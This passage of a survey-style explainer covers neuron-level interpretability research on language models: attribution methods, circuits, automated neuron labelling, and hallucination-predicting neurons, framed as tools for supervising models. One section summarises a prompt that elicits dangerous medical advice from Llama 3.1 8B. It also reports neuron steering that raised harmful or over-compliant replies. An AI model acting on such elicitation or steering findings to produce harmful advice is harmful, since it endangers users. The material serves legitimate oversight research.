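| Integrated Gradients | 0.98 | 0.78 | 1.76 |

Plain activation times gradient assigns more than twice the correct total credit. Freezing the gate leaves the product 0.88 × a × b and makes the total exactly double, because each factor gets credit for the whole product. Halving each factor's credit corrects this. Without the halving, a contribution that passed through ten MLP blocks would be counted 1,024 times. Arora and colleagues prove that with the half rule the scores conserve the output from layer to layer, which Integrated Gradients achieves only by summing many gradients. Their proof covers the zero baseline. With a contrasting input, the RelP scores may not add up exactly, because the frozen terms would have had different values on that input.

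The table also shows a drawback of freezing. Integrated Gradients gives more credit to *a* than to *b* because *a* both enters the product and opens the gate. RelP ignores the effect on the gate. It treats attention the same way, so a neuron that affected the answer only by changing which words the model attended to would score zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that RelP improved less on plain gradients for attention outputs than for MLP outputs, and they think better rules for attention might help. RelP users also have to choose suitable rules for each type of architecture.

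The improvement can be very large where the curvature lies mainly in the normalisation and the MLP blocks. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues took 100 pairs of sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, swapped activations between the two sentences of each pair, and compared the true effects with estimates that take little compute. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the true effects had a correlation of 0.006 with the estimates from plain gradients and 0.956 with those from RelP. These scores were for whole MLP blocks, so they are weak evidence about whether RelP ranks single neurons correctly.

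### Singular and plural verbs

Arora and colleagues tested single neurons on four tasks from *Sparse Feature Circuits*. In each task, the model reads the beginning of a sentence and has to continue it with a verb that agrees with the subject.

| Task | Beginning of sentence | Right verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
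| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each sentence is paired with one in which the relevant noun switches between singular and plural, such as "The parent" for "The parents". For each task, the researchers computed each neuron's average attribution over 300 pairs, using the difference between the two verbs' logits as the output. For circuits of many sizes, they kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activation, and measured faithfulness and circuit completeness on 40 held-out pairs. A neuron that mattered at two words counted as two units.

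With Integrated Gradients as the scoring method, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than equally effective circuits of output coordinates. That closed much of the gap between neurons and SAE features, though the features still had a slight advantage. With RelP, neurons matched the features, and about 200 of the model's almost 460,000 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and circuit completeness. RelP also needed less compute, taking one backward pass where Integrated Gradients took ten. It helped the SAEs much less, with a slight improvement for those trained on MLP outputs and none for those trained on the residual stream.

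The comparison was fair to the SAEs, since the researchers let an SAE's leftover error join the circuit as a single unit whenever its score was high enough. The results were similar for two of Google's Gemma 2 models, and when the researchers computed the scores with zero as the baseline instead of partner sentences. The zero baseline matters in practice because a supervisor trying to explain a model's answer will rarely have a matching sentence that differs in just one respect. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which scores larger components such as attention heads, RelP only tied with a plain gradient method on average.

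Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP, so it is harder to explain why they needed 1,500 neurons to account for half of the behaviour. They followed the set-up of *Sparse Feature Circuits*. If they also used its definition of a neuron, they were counting output coordinates, which would explain most of the difference. But Pythia-70M is also a far smaller model, and it lacks the gated MLP blocks that Arora and colleagues suspect make neurons sparser in newer models. So 200 neurons may not be enough in every architecture.

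SAEs themselves provide some support for using neurons as the unit of analysis. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes two SAEs that differed only in their random seed, both trained on the MLP outputs of one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Of the features in these SAEs, 4.39% closely matched the output vector of a single neuron, and they accounted for 19.2% of all activity. These features reappeared in the other SAE 83.4% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the remaining features. Features that matched a neuron therefore made up most of those found in both SAEs, even though they were a small share of the total.

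A small circuit of neurons can still be hard to understand. When Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 units for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", they found a sensible overall pattern. The important neurons at "secretaries" and "near" were mostly in the middle layers and encoded the noun's grammatical number, while those at "cars", just before the verb, were in the last layers and encoded the verb's number. One neuron in layer 17 responded to plural nouns in several languages. But the highest-scoring neuron had positive activations on the English word "it" and negative ones on various Russian, and apparently Ukrainian, nouns and pronouns. It plausibly has something to do with the singular, but it doesn't correspond to a clean concept.

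The connections between neurons are even harder to understand than the list of neurons. The researchers scored the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, up to 500,000 on a given sentence, by how much of the output flowed through each one. They had to keep about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness, which is too many to read in a diagram, while a list of 200 neurons fits on a few pages. The circuits also contain only MLP neurons. The attention blocks kept running throughout the tests, so the results show that few neurons are necessary when attention runs as usual, but they don't explain how attention carries the subject's grammatical number to the verb.

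### From Dallas to Austin

A supervisor can check subject-verb agreement from the output. The second experiment comes closer to the reason for looking inside a model, which is to learn what the output doesn't show. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model could reach the answer, Austin, in at least two ways that produce the same output. It could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

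Researchers at Anthropic had already studied this question in a different model and found signs of the intermediate step. They used attribution graphs built on transcoders, which are auxiliary networks similar to SAEs. Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether the step would also appear in plain neurons. They took the sum of the model's five highest logits as the output, used zero as the baseline, and kept every neuron whose RelP score was at least 0.5% of that sum, which left 257 neurons.

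To interpret them, the researchers used descriptions that another language model had written for each neuron in an earlier project. From the 257 they selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted these by hand into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | What the descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | the word "capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
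| State | 6 | the word "state" in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | capitals, in all four descriptions |
| Say Austin | 3 | words ending in "un", for one of the three |

The first three groups correspond to words in the question. The "Texas" group would be the intermediate step, and the last two would prepare the answer. The Anthropic researchers had found the same categories in a different model, using different units.

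The researchers then used steering to test whether each group does what its name suggests. They replaced the activation h of every neuron in a group with α × h, with α between −4 and 4, and let the rest of the network run. Setting α to 0 ablates the group, a value above 1 amplifies it, and a negative value reverses it. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the direction that their names predicted. For example, when the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Steering the "State" group didn't change the top answer.

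The "Texas" result is the most informative. A model with only a direct association between Dallas and Austin should not switch to another state's capital when it loses two neurons related to Texas. The intervention is therefore evidence that the model identifies the state first and then its capital, which its answer alone could not establish. The model may also have a direct association that works alongside this two-step route, since such backups are common, as with the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small.

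The researchers ran a larger test on L23/N8079−, the highest-scoring member of the "Say a capital" group. The label refers to neuron 8,079 in layer 23, and the minus sign means its negative activations. A gated neuron can be strongly positive or strongly negative and often responds to different things in the two cases, so each sign has its own description. The description for this neuron's negative activations was the word "is" in statements about state capitals. On each of 50 questions about different cities, the researchers multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and tracked the probability of three answers, which for Dallas would be "Austin", "Texas" and "Dallas".

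In most of the 50 questions, changing this single neuron was enough to make the state the top answer instead of its capital, a large effect for one neuron out of almost 460,000. The state is the result of the intermediate step, so this error is what one would expect if the neuron helps the model move from a state to its capital. The intervention was also milder than the range allowed for the groups, since the multipliers kept the neuron's activation between zero and twice its normal value.

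### How far to trust the six groups

The selection of the 23 neurons is the weakest part of the Dallas case. Arora and colleagues knew which categories the earlier study had found and chose neurons with meaningful descriptions, so it is not very surprising that these neurons fell into those categories. The other 234 neurons also passed the attribution threshold. They may help with the same steps, do something unrelated to the question, or support a different route to the answer. Steering shows that the named groups can affect the answer, but the 23 neurons have no faithfulness or circuit completeness score of their own, so we can't tell how much of the computation they account for.

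The descriptions also left plenty of room for judgement. One of the two "Dallas" neurons has a description that is mainly about Houston, and one of the "Say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". Both assignments are defensible, since Houston is another Texan city and a neuron that promotes a certain sound or spelling might well help to produce "Austin". But with 257 neurons and a list of expected categories, a motivated reader could probably defend several other assignments.

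The steering strength raises a similar concern. The researchers chose one value of α for each group from a range that reached four times the normal activation in either direction, so each group had several chances to produce the expected change. The extreme values may also put the network in a state it never reaches in normal use. Scaling random groups of the other 234 neurons by the same amounts would show how often an arbitrary group changes the answer, and whether the change ever looks as meaningful as the switch to another state's capital. This concern applies less to the test of L23/N8079−, which used the same scale of multipliers for all 50 questions.

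The researchers also removed 12 neurons from every circuit by hand. These neurons had high scores in all the datasets and at many positions in the text, and seemed to be always active, so they gave no information about any particular task. Removing them makes the circuits easier to read. Their high scores may come partly from the scoring method. The researchers measured scores against a baseline of zero, which gives an always-active neuron credit for its constant contribution. Using a contrasting question as the baseline would cancel most of that credit. The researchers also took the sum of five logits as the output, so a neuron could score highly by raising all five without favouring Austin. Excluding always-active neurons is risky when using circuits to supervise training, though, because a habit that a model shows in every context, such as flattering the user, might well depend on them.

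Another experiment in the paper depends less on human judgement. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and searched for neurons whose attribution scores depended on the last digit of the sum. They found at least one for each of the ten digits. The best was a neuron in layer 21 for sums ending in 1. When a sum ending in 1 was compared with a sum ending in another digit, the neuron's score was higher for the sum ending in 1 in 99.9% of cases. For the other digits, the figure for the best neuron was between 93.9% and 99.8%.

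A search through so many neurons might turn up such patterns by accident, so as a control the researchers repeated it for remainders that should play no part in decimal addition. Arithmetic determined the categories in advance. As expected, no neuron did much better than chance for divisors that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7. The only other clear cases were one neuron for odd and even sums and one for multiples of 5, both of which depend on the last digit.

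The automatic descriptions missed all this. The layer 21 neuron's description was about the word "and" before items in a list, and most of the others mentioned numbers or dates but not the digit. If the researchers had selected addition neurons by their descriptions, as they did for Dallas, they would have overlooked some of the most informative ones. So the 234 neurons they set aside in the Dallas case may include some that are as important to the answer as the 23 they kept.

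All of these tasks are simple. The answer is a single token or close to it, and the researchers already knew it and had a good idea of the steps that lead to it. A supervisor would more often want to know why a model wrote a misleading paragraph or chose a strange action after a long chain of steps, and wouldn't have a list of expected categories. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe neurons.

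### Training a model to have few connections

In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI took the opposite approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark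 and copies the second to the end of the string. Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that very long lists would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets, and the full model did make that mistake. Arora and colleagues did not use the Dallas circuit to predict any such unexpected failure.

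The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, and the researchers consider it unlikely that such models will ever match frontier models. They have not scaled past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and even the simple circuits they examined each took a researcher about a day of work. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between the activations of the two. Changing the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's behaviour as intended, but these results are preliminary. Tracing neurons in Llama requires no extra training and works on a model that people already use, but it yields hundreds of neurons that nobody designed to be readable.

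A small circuit with a good score can also be wrong, however it was found. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller. But the same search method also found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate on a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. In a more natural task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" after text such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged". All the sentences used for the search had one male and one female name. Many of the resulting circuits followed the rule "choose the opposite gender to the second name", which works on those sentences but fails when both names have the same gender. The full model was right in 81% of the same-gender cases, so it must have been using a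 different method.

In a comment on Drori's post, another researcher suspected that recent work on neurons might have a similar problem, but had not checked. Anyone who ablates thousands of units at once can find a set whose effects happen to cancel out, making the few remaining units appear to do the job alone. Arora and colleagues are less exposed to this problem than the OpenAI method because they rank neurons by their attribution in the intact model instead of searching for the subset that scores best after ablation. Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful for much the same reason. But the 40 held-out pairs in each verb task follow the same sentence pattern as the 300 used for the ranking, so they could not reveal whether a circuit had picked up a rule specific to that pattern. The commenter proposed a stricter test in which an adversary chooses which units outside the circuit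 to ablate, trying to make the result as bad as possible. Unlike a circuit that relies on chance cancellation, one that computes the answer itself should keep working under most such choices.

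## Grouping and describing neurons automatically

In the Dallas case, the researchers selected and grouped the neurons by hand. A supervisor could not do that for thousands of answers. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates both steps. Its pipeline takes the circuits for a set of related prompts, groups the neurons by what drives them and how they affect the output, and has a language model describe each group.

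### Scoring a description by its predictions

ADAG extends an older method for describing single neurons. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2 and then score the explanations. According to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, the vast majority scored poorly, though more than 1,000 reached at least 0.8 out of 1. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the 0.6% of explanations that GPT-4 had scored highest and found that even these had a precision of 0.64, meaning about a third of the activations they predicted did not happen.

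Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved the method and applied it to all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, and separately for its positive and negative activations, it works like this:

1. Run the model on a large collection of chats and web pages, and keep the excerpts on which the neuron is most active. Each excerpt has at most 95 tokens, 30 of which are a fixed preamble.
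2. Show 10 to 20 of these excerpts to an explainer model, with the strongly activating tokens marked, and ask what they have in common. Do this 25 times with varying excerpts to get 25 candidate descriptions.
3. Give each description to a simulator, which is a second model trained to predict the neuron's activation at every token, from 0 to 10, using only the description and the text.
4. Compare the predictions with the real activations on 25 new excerpts, of which 20 activate the neuron strongly and five are random. Keep the description that predicts best.

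The comparison uses the Pearson correlation. With a for the real activations, p for the predicted ones and a bar for an average,

score = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Suppose a neuron responds to deadlines, and the simulator gets two candidate descriptions of it:

| | Submissions | are | due | September | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | – |
| Predicted from "deadlines" | 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0.97 |
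| Predicted from "short words" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.24 |

Trying many candidate descriptions of a neuron helps a lot. For one neuron in the last layer, five attempts included a vague description about technical terms, which scored 0.04, and a list of word fragments such as "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86.

Describing the whole model cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron. On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55, although the expert could see the simulator's scores and revise. With a simulator that had no special training, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, so the absolute score depends heavily on the simulator. Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator might learn to give higher scores to wording that people find less meaningful.

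They also point out that the descriptions cover only the strongest activations, while the neurons that matter for an answer may be active at a lower level. This may help explain why the automatic descriptions in the addition experiment missed the last digit.

More fundamentally, this score doesn't measure what the neuron does to the output. If we reversed a neuron's output vector, the neuron would suppress everything it used to promote, but it would still fire on the same tokens and its description would get the same score. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in 2023, giving the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might help the model predict a capital letter or count sentences.

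### Two profiles for every neuron

ADAG therefore records the causes and the effects of each activation separately. For a neuron with activation h, it computes two lists of numbers on every prompt:

input profile: xᵢ · ∂h/∂xᵢ for each input token i

output profile: h × ∂(logit j)/∂h for each candidate next token j

The vector xᵢ represents token i at the model's input. The input profile divides the neuron's activation among the prompt's tokens, and the output profile estimates how much the neuron promoted or suppressed each of the model's five most likely next tokens. Both use RelP, the method from the previous section that freezes the nonlinear parts of the network.

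Arora and colleagues used the input profiles to find out how much of the preceding text a neuron depends on. They took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found the 20 excerpts from 1,000 web documents that activated each one most strongly. The eight preceding tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers, and explained less and less in later layers. Neurons can also affect predictions at later tokens. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

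This is a problem for descriptions based on short snippets. A highlighted word shows where the neuron fired, but the cause may be a sentence or two earlier. An explainer that sees only a few words around the highlight will describe whatever those words have in common. Longer snippets help only partly, because the highlighting still marks where the neuron fired, not what caused it to fire. The web excerpts that Choi and colleagues used were 65 tokens long and could start anywhere in a document, so they could not reveal a dependence on text before the excerpt. The locality test has a similar limit, since it cut documents off after 128 tokens. In a long conversation, the relevant text could be much further away.

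### From profiles to labelled groups

To group the neurons, ADAG first measures how similar they are. On each prompt it compares two neurons' input profiles and their output profiles using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and −1 for opposites. It sets negative values to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two:

similarity = 2 × input × output / (input + output)

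If two neurons both respond to "Dallas", their input similarity might be 0.9. If one raises "Austin" and the other lowers it, their output similarity is negative and the harmonic mean is 0, so they will probably end up in different groups. If their output similarity were 0.1, the harmonic mean would still be only 0.18, while an ordinary average would be 0.5.

ADAG averages these similarities over all prompts where both neurons appear and uses the averages as link strengths in a network. Spectral clustering then divides the network into groups, keeping most of the strong links within groups. When the researchers made 64 groups from circuits for questions about state capitals, fewer than 0.1% of neuron pairs within a group had opposite effects on every output. The share was 10% to 23% with standard clustering methods, which were applied to the two profiles joined end to end and tended to produce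 one huge group.

But ADAG's groups aren't clearly separated. They averaged 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how much better neurons fit their own group than the next best one. The researchers also choose the number of groups by hand, so the grouping isn't fully automatic.

Each group gets two descriptions, one for its average input profile and one for its average output profile. The first comes from the explainer and simulator models of Choi and colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the second from prompts with possible next tokens and the group's effect on each token, from −10 to 10. It then predicts the effects from the description alone, and the score is again the correlation between predicted and actual effects. Another model condenses both descriptions into a label of a few words.

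The researchers tested the descriptions on eight hand-made groups from the Dallas circuit. For input profiles, the language model's descriptions scored 0.77 on average and a human expert's scored 0.78. For output profiles, the averages were 0.81 for the language model and 0.65 for the expert. The lead on outputs probably overstates how much better the language model's descriptions are, because it had 20 attempts per description and kept the best one, and it may also be better at decoding its own phrasing than a person's.

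### Capitals and sums

The full ADAG pipeline processed the capital questions without a human selecting neurons. On the Dallas question, Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Both effects fit the labels and match the earlier manual analysis. The pipeline also found groups that lower the probability of the correct answer, such as one labelled as suppressing southern capitals. Ablating that group raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

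Most of the other groups in the Dallas circuit hardly affected the answer, and many had labels about other states. The labels are not very stable. For the same group number, one table in the paper has "Los Angeles California" and another has "state tokens". Some of the longer descriptions are partly nonsense. The description of what drives the "Dallas Texas" group, for example, lists "hard drinks" as a location. That group's label was still sensible, but someone who read only the label would not know how unreliable its basis was.

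Addition was harder. The researchers made 256 groups from the circuits for 10,000 sums and looked closely at 18 + 24. One group, "sums near 42", was active mainly for sums around 40 and 140, so its label was reasonably accurate. But ablating it left the correct answer at 93.8%, and doubling it gave a slightly lower 89.1%. Ablating or doubling any single group did not change the top answer. Earlier work had found that this model adds by combining many rough rules, so the other groups can probably compensate for the loss of any one. The answer may therefore not depend on any single group, even if all the groups are labelled accurately.

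### Groups that fire together, and groups that serve a task

ADAG needs an output to explain before it can group anything. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, instead grouped neurons that tend to be active together, as the 2018 work on GoogLeNet did. They recorded a layer's MLP activations on many texts as a matrix A, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximated it as

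A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a group, with a weight for every neuron, and Y gives how strongly each group is present at each token. The method is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation because only Y must be nonnegative. Z can contain negative numbers, which suits language models because their activations can be negative. To keep the groups small, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each column to zero.

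All the texts share one Z, so a group keeps its identity from one text to the next, unlike the groups in the 2018 photographs. A neuron can also belong to several groups, whereas ADAG puts each neuron in exactly one. This matters for polysemantic neurons. In GPT-2 Large, for example, the groups for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each also had some of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit and lowered the others in 40 of 42 cases. The neurons specific to Tuesday raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 but lowered "Monday" by 3.3, so they mostly ruled out other days, which a supervisor could not learn from the label "Tuesday".

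On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, these groups were about as good as publicly available SAEs at detecting concepts in text, and better at steering the model towards them. But in the steering test, Shafran and colleagues tried amplifying and reversing each group at seven strengths and counted the best result, so a group could score well whether it promoted its concept or suppressed it. They also used fewer than 500 groups per layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that systematic large-scale comparisons with SAEs remain limited.

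One can also group neurons by the tasks they contribute to, without describing them in words. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, assembled 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. In six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, they scored neurons by activation times gradient, using the other prompt in each pair as the baseline, and kept the top 0.1% for each task.

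Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, while two from different domains shared 3.0%. The researchers then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with those from the alternative prompt and tested the model on another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% when both tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% when they were not. Shared vocabulary might explain some of the overlap, since social tasks mention people and physical tasks mention objects. But GPT-2, which can represent such words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, showed only the division between language and everything else.

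The effect of these groups on behaviour has been measured, so nobody has to infer it from a label. But the groups are very coarse. Knowing that a neuron helps with social reasoning doesn't show whether the model used it to comfort the user or to manipulate them. Han and colleagues could also find groups only for tasks they had thought of and could write as pairs of prompts.

### When a label misstates the effect

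The experiment most relevant to safety shows how misleading labels can be. An earlier Transluce study found a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous medical advice. In the prompt, a hurried user complains about the model's "ridiculous" advice and has forgotten which of five leftover pills to take next. Arora and colleagues traced circuits for more than 150 variants of this prompt and used ADAG to sort the neurons into 20 groups. They then ablated or doubled each group on the original prompt, generated 50 replies each time, and used another model to judge how many were harmful. The margin of error was about six percentage points.

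| Group label | Harmful replies, group ablated | Harmful replies, group doubled |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 28% | 28% |
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| safety refusal trigger | 28% | 66% |
| advice safety refusal | 46% | 42% |

The method worked well for the first two groups. "Pills safety redirect" has only 13 neurons, responds to the word "pills", and makes harmful replies less likely, as its label suggests. The second group responds to "ridiculous" and makes harmful replies more likely. Across the prompt variants, each group's attributions also correlated with how often the prompt worked (−0.70 for the first group and 0.71 for the second).

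The next two groups have the opposite effect from what their labels suggest. A developer who wanted a safer model might amplify the "safety refusal trigger", but doing so more than doubled the share of harmful replies. The same developer would want to protect "medication safety deflection", but ablating it eliminated harmful replies, and the judge found none of the resulting text incoherent. Correlation would not have been a reliable substitute for the label. It was positive for the "safety refusal trigger", which fits the steering result, but −0.57 for "medication safety deflection", which fits the misleading label.

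ADAG does describe effects on the output, so the missing output vector can't be the cause. One likely reason is that ADAG measures effects on the first token of the reply. A group may make a cautious-sounding opening more likely while the rest of the reply still recommends the pills. Steering also applies to every neuron in the group at every token, including the reply's tokens, which the circuits did not cover.

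The steering results also call for caution. Doubling raised the share of harmful replies for 17 of the 20 groups, and ablating also raised it for ten of those 17. "Advice safety refusal" is one of the ten, so its figures don't show whether it protects against harm or promotes it. Disturbing the model in almost any way seems to make harmful replies to this prompt more common. As in the Dallas case, steering random sets of neurons would be a useful control. The largest changes, to 0%, 88% and 90%, are unlikely to come from general disturbance alone.

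A supervisor can catch a misleading label by writing down what the label implies, steering the group, and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. This requires a way to measure the behaviour. Here the judge model could do so by reading the replies, because the harm was visible in the text, but a fault that the outputs do not reveal would be much harder to measure.

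## Neurons linked to false answers

When a language model invents a fact, researchers call it a hallucination. Hallucinations usually read as fluently as true statements, so a reader who doesn't already know the answer cannot tell the difference. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *H-Neurons* that fewer than one in 1,000 of a model's neurons are enough to predict hallucinations. They call these H-neurons, short for hallucination-associated neurons, and claim that these neurons also influence the model's behaviour.

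### From answers to a short list of neurons

Gao and colleagues score each neuron by the length of the vector it adds to its MLP block's output, relative to the length of the whole output:

contribution of neuron j = ‖nⱼwⱼ‖ / ‖n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …‖

If two neurons add (3, 0) and (0, 4), the block's output is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so their contributions are 0.6 and 0.8. These add up to 1.4 rather than 1, so the score lacks conservation. It also ignores direction, so a neuron that pushes the model towards "Paris" gets the same score as one that pushes equally hard against it. The score measures a neuron's effect on its own block's output, not on the answer, although the researchers describe it as a measure of causal efficacy.

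They selected the neurons as follows:

1. Ask the model each question from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, ten times with random sampling. Keep the questions it gets right every time and those it gets wrong every time, leaving out refusals. Collect 1,000 of each.
2. Have GPT-4o mark the words that contain the actual answer. Average each neuron's contribution over those tokens, and separately over the rest of the response.
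3. Train a linear classifier to separate the answer tokens of false responses from everything else, which includes the answer tokens of true responses and the filler words of both.
4. Penalise the classifier's weights θ so that most of them become zero, and keep the neurons whose weights are positive.

The last two steps minimise

loss = classification error + λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

The penalty grows in proportion to the size of a neuron's weight, so the weight stays at zero unless changing it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The researchers chose λ partly by how well the model still answered trivia questions with the selected neurons suppressed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the procedure selected about nine of the 458,752 neurons.

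### How well they predict

The test sets had equal numbers of true and false answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy for the same number of random neurons in brackets.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedicine | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
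| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The classifiers were trained only on trivia questions, so the results on biomedical questions are encouraging. The last column covers questions about things that do not exist, such as a made-up medicine. On these questions, Llama 3.1 8B is a clear exception to the paper's claim that H-neurons beat random neurons in every setting.

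Classifiers with these accuracies would be unreliable for flagging false answers where such answers are rare. Suppose a classifier is right about 80% of both true and false answers, and 10% of the model's answers are false. Out of 1,000 answers, the classifier flags 80 of the 100 false ones and 180 of the 900 true ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged answers are false.

Random neurons are also a weak baseline for a supervisor, who wants to know whether H-neurons provide information that the outputs don't. A supervisor can often detect a hallucination by asking the model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree. H-neurons would be most useful when this check fails because the model gives the same false answer every time. Gao and colleagues did not compare H-neurons with this check.

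### Scaling the neurons up and down

The researchers tested whether the neurons affect behaviour by multiplying the neurons' activations by a factor α between 0 and 3. They suspected that hallucination is one form of over-compliance, in which the model answers because the user wants an answer. They therefore measured how often the model accepted a false premise in a question (such as that cats have feathers), adopted made-up information from the prompt, gave up a correct answer when the user doubted it, or followed a harmful instruction.

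Compliance generally rose with α. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of α, going from full suppression to triple strength adds seven to nine points. But as α increased, Gemma 3 4B gave in to doubting users more often at first and then less often, perhaps because large values push the network outside its normal range.

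Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons control over-compliance, but they do not describe scaling random neurons for comparison. That comparison matters because, in the medical example of the previous section, disturbing the model in almost any way made harmful replies more common. None of the four tests measured false answers to ordinary questions. The researchers also say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough for effective control.

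### Pretraining or later training

A language model is first pretrained to predict text, and later training turns this base model into an assistant. To find out when the H-neurons arise, Gao and colleagues took the classifiers trained on the assistants and applied them unchanged to the base models. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random false answer gets a higher score than a random true one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The AUROC was above 0.5 for all six models on all three datasets, and above 0.86 on trivia for the two Mistral models.

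The researchers also ranked all neurons by how much the later training had changed their weights, and H-neurons tended to be among those that changed less. The researchers infer that H-neurons arise in pretraining, which rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true, and that later training leaves them mostly unchanged.

The AUROC results are good evidence that the base model already carries the predictive signal. They are weaker evidence that the neurons affect the base model's behaviour, because the researchers do not report scaling them in base models. A neuron whose weights barely change can also change role if the layers around it change.

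### Two attempts to reproduce the result

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained such classifiers on six kinds of task for each of five models with three to eight billion weights. The average AUROC was 0.783 when a classifier was tested on the same kind of task it was trained on, and 0.563 when it was tested on a different kind. Transfer between law and science was a partial exception, with an AUROC of about 0.7 in both directions. Some transfers were far below chance. For one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, because the neurons that predicted errors in code predicted correct answers to moral questions.

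This result may not contradict the biomedical results, because the tasks were much further apart. They included judging the sentiment of financial news and finding vulnerabilities in code, where a wrong label is not an invented fact. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 examples. The two studies are compatible if the signal carries over between short factual questions but not to errors in general.

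Vaddi and Vaddi also scaled the H-neurons in three models and measured the rate of false answers directly. Setting the neurons to zero changed the rate by about 0.2 percentage points, and no scaling factor had a significant effect. They conclude that H-neurons can be used to detect false answers but not to change how often a model gives them.

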